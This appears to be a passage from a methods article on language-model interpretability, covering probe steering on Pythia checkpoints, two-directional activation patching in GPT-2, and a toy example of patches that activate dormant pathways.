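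A probe's direction may not even track the model's answers. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied snapshots of the Pythia models from throughout training. In six models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The largest model's answers did not indicate that variable well until the end of training.

Xun then pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction and measured the effect as

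*z* = (effect of the push − average effect of random pushes) / standard deviation of the random effects.

In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training step, *z* was between −2 and 2. Four pushes made the answers significantly worse, and one improved them, with *z* = 2.49. About two of 48 results would fall outside that range by chance, so the single improvement is weak evidence of a real effect.

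The paper describes this as a lag, with information becoming readable before it affects the output. But steering almost never worked, even at the end of training, so the results show a gap between reading and steering more clearly than a lag. Steering along a different direction might have worked, as it did for the birth-year probes, so a failure to steer along a probe's weights doesn't rule out an effect of the variable itself. Researchers should choose the steering layer and direction by their effects on a separate set of prompts, not by probe accuracy.

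### States that back each other up

Patching one state at a time can miss a state that matters. Suppose two internal states each record whether the prompt lists options, and the model uses elimination if *either* one indicates that it does. If a researcher replaces only one state with its value from the open version of the prompt, the model still uses elimination because of the other. A researcher who patched them separately would conclude that neither matters, even though replacing both would make the model switch strategies.

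Patching in the opposite direction would reveal the effect, because adding a single state from the multiple-choice version to an open prompt would be enough to make the model eliminate options. If elimination instead required both states to record options, replacing either one in a multiple-choice run would stop it, while adding just one to an open run would have no effect.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found both patterns in GPT-2 small. The model read a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" and had to continue it with "Ann". They measured how strongly the model preferred the right name, in log-odds. Patching one attention head's normal output into a run with different names raised this preference by 2.58. Patching the head's output from that run into the normal run lowered it by only 0.29. The head would seem unimportant if we looked only at the second number.

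Such interactions tend to grow as the two prompts become less alike. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions of patching ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.996. When the prompts contained different names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A multiple-choice question and its open version differ by a whole list of options, so researchers should expect large interactions, patch in both directions, and test groups of states as well as single ones.

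### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

A researcher who wants to change only the model's strategy might patch a single direction of the hidden state. This can change the model's behavior through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose the hidden state holds three numbers, (*x*, *x*, 0), where *x* is 1 if the prompt lists options and −1 if it doesn't. The model eliminates when

first number + 2 × third number

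is positive. On ordinary prompts the third number is always 0, so the strategy depends only on the first. The second number records the format, but the model ignores it.

Now the researcher takes a multiple-choice prompt, with the state (1, 1, 0), and patches in the value from the open version along the direction (0, 1, 1), which mixes the second and third numbers. The component of the state along this direction is proportional to their sum, which has to change from 1 to −1. The patch spreads that change of −2 equally over the two numbers and gives

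(1, 0, −1).

The model's score is now 1 − 2 = −1, so it stops eliminating. The patch activated a number that is normally always zero, through a record of format that the model does not otherwise use. It did not change the number that the model normally uses, even though it seems to have acted on the state that controls the strategy.

Replacing the second and third numbers in full exposes the problem, because the state becomes (1, −1, 0), the score stays at 1, and the model still eliminates. Researchers should therefore be suspicious when patching one direction has a large effect but patching its whole component has none. They can also check whether the patched state contains values that never occur on ordinary prompts, such as the −1 in the third position.
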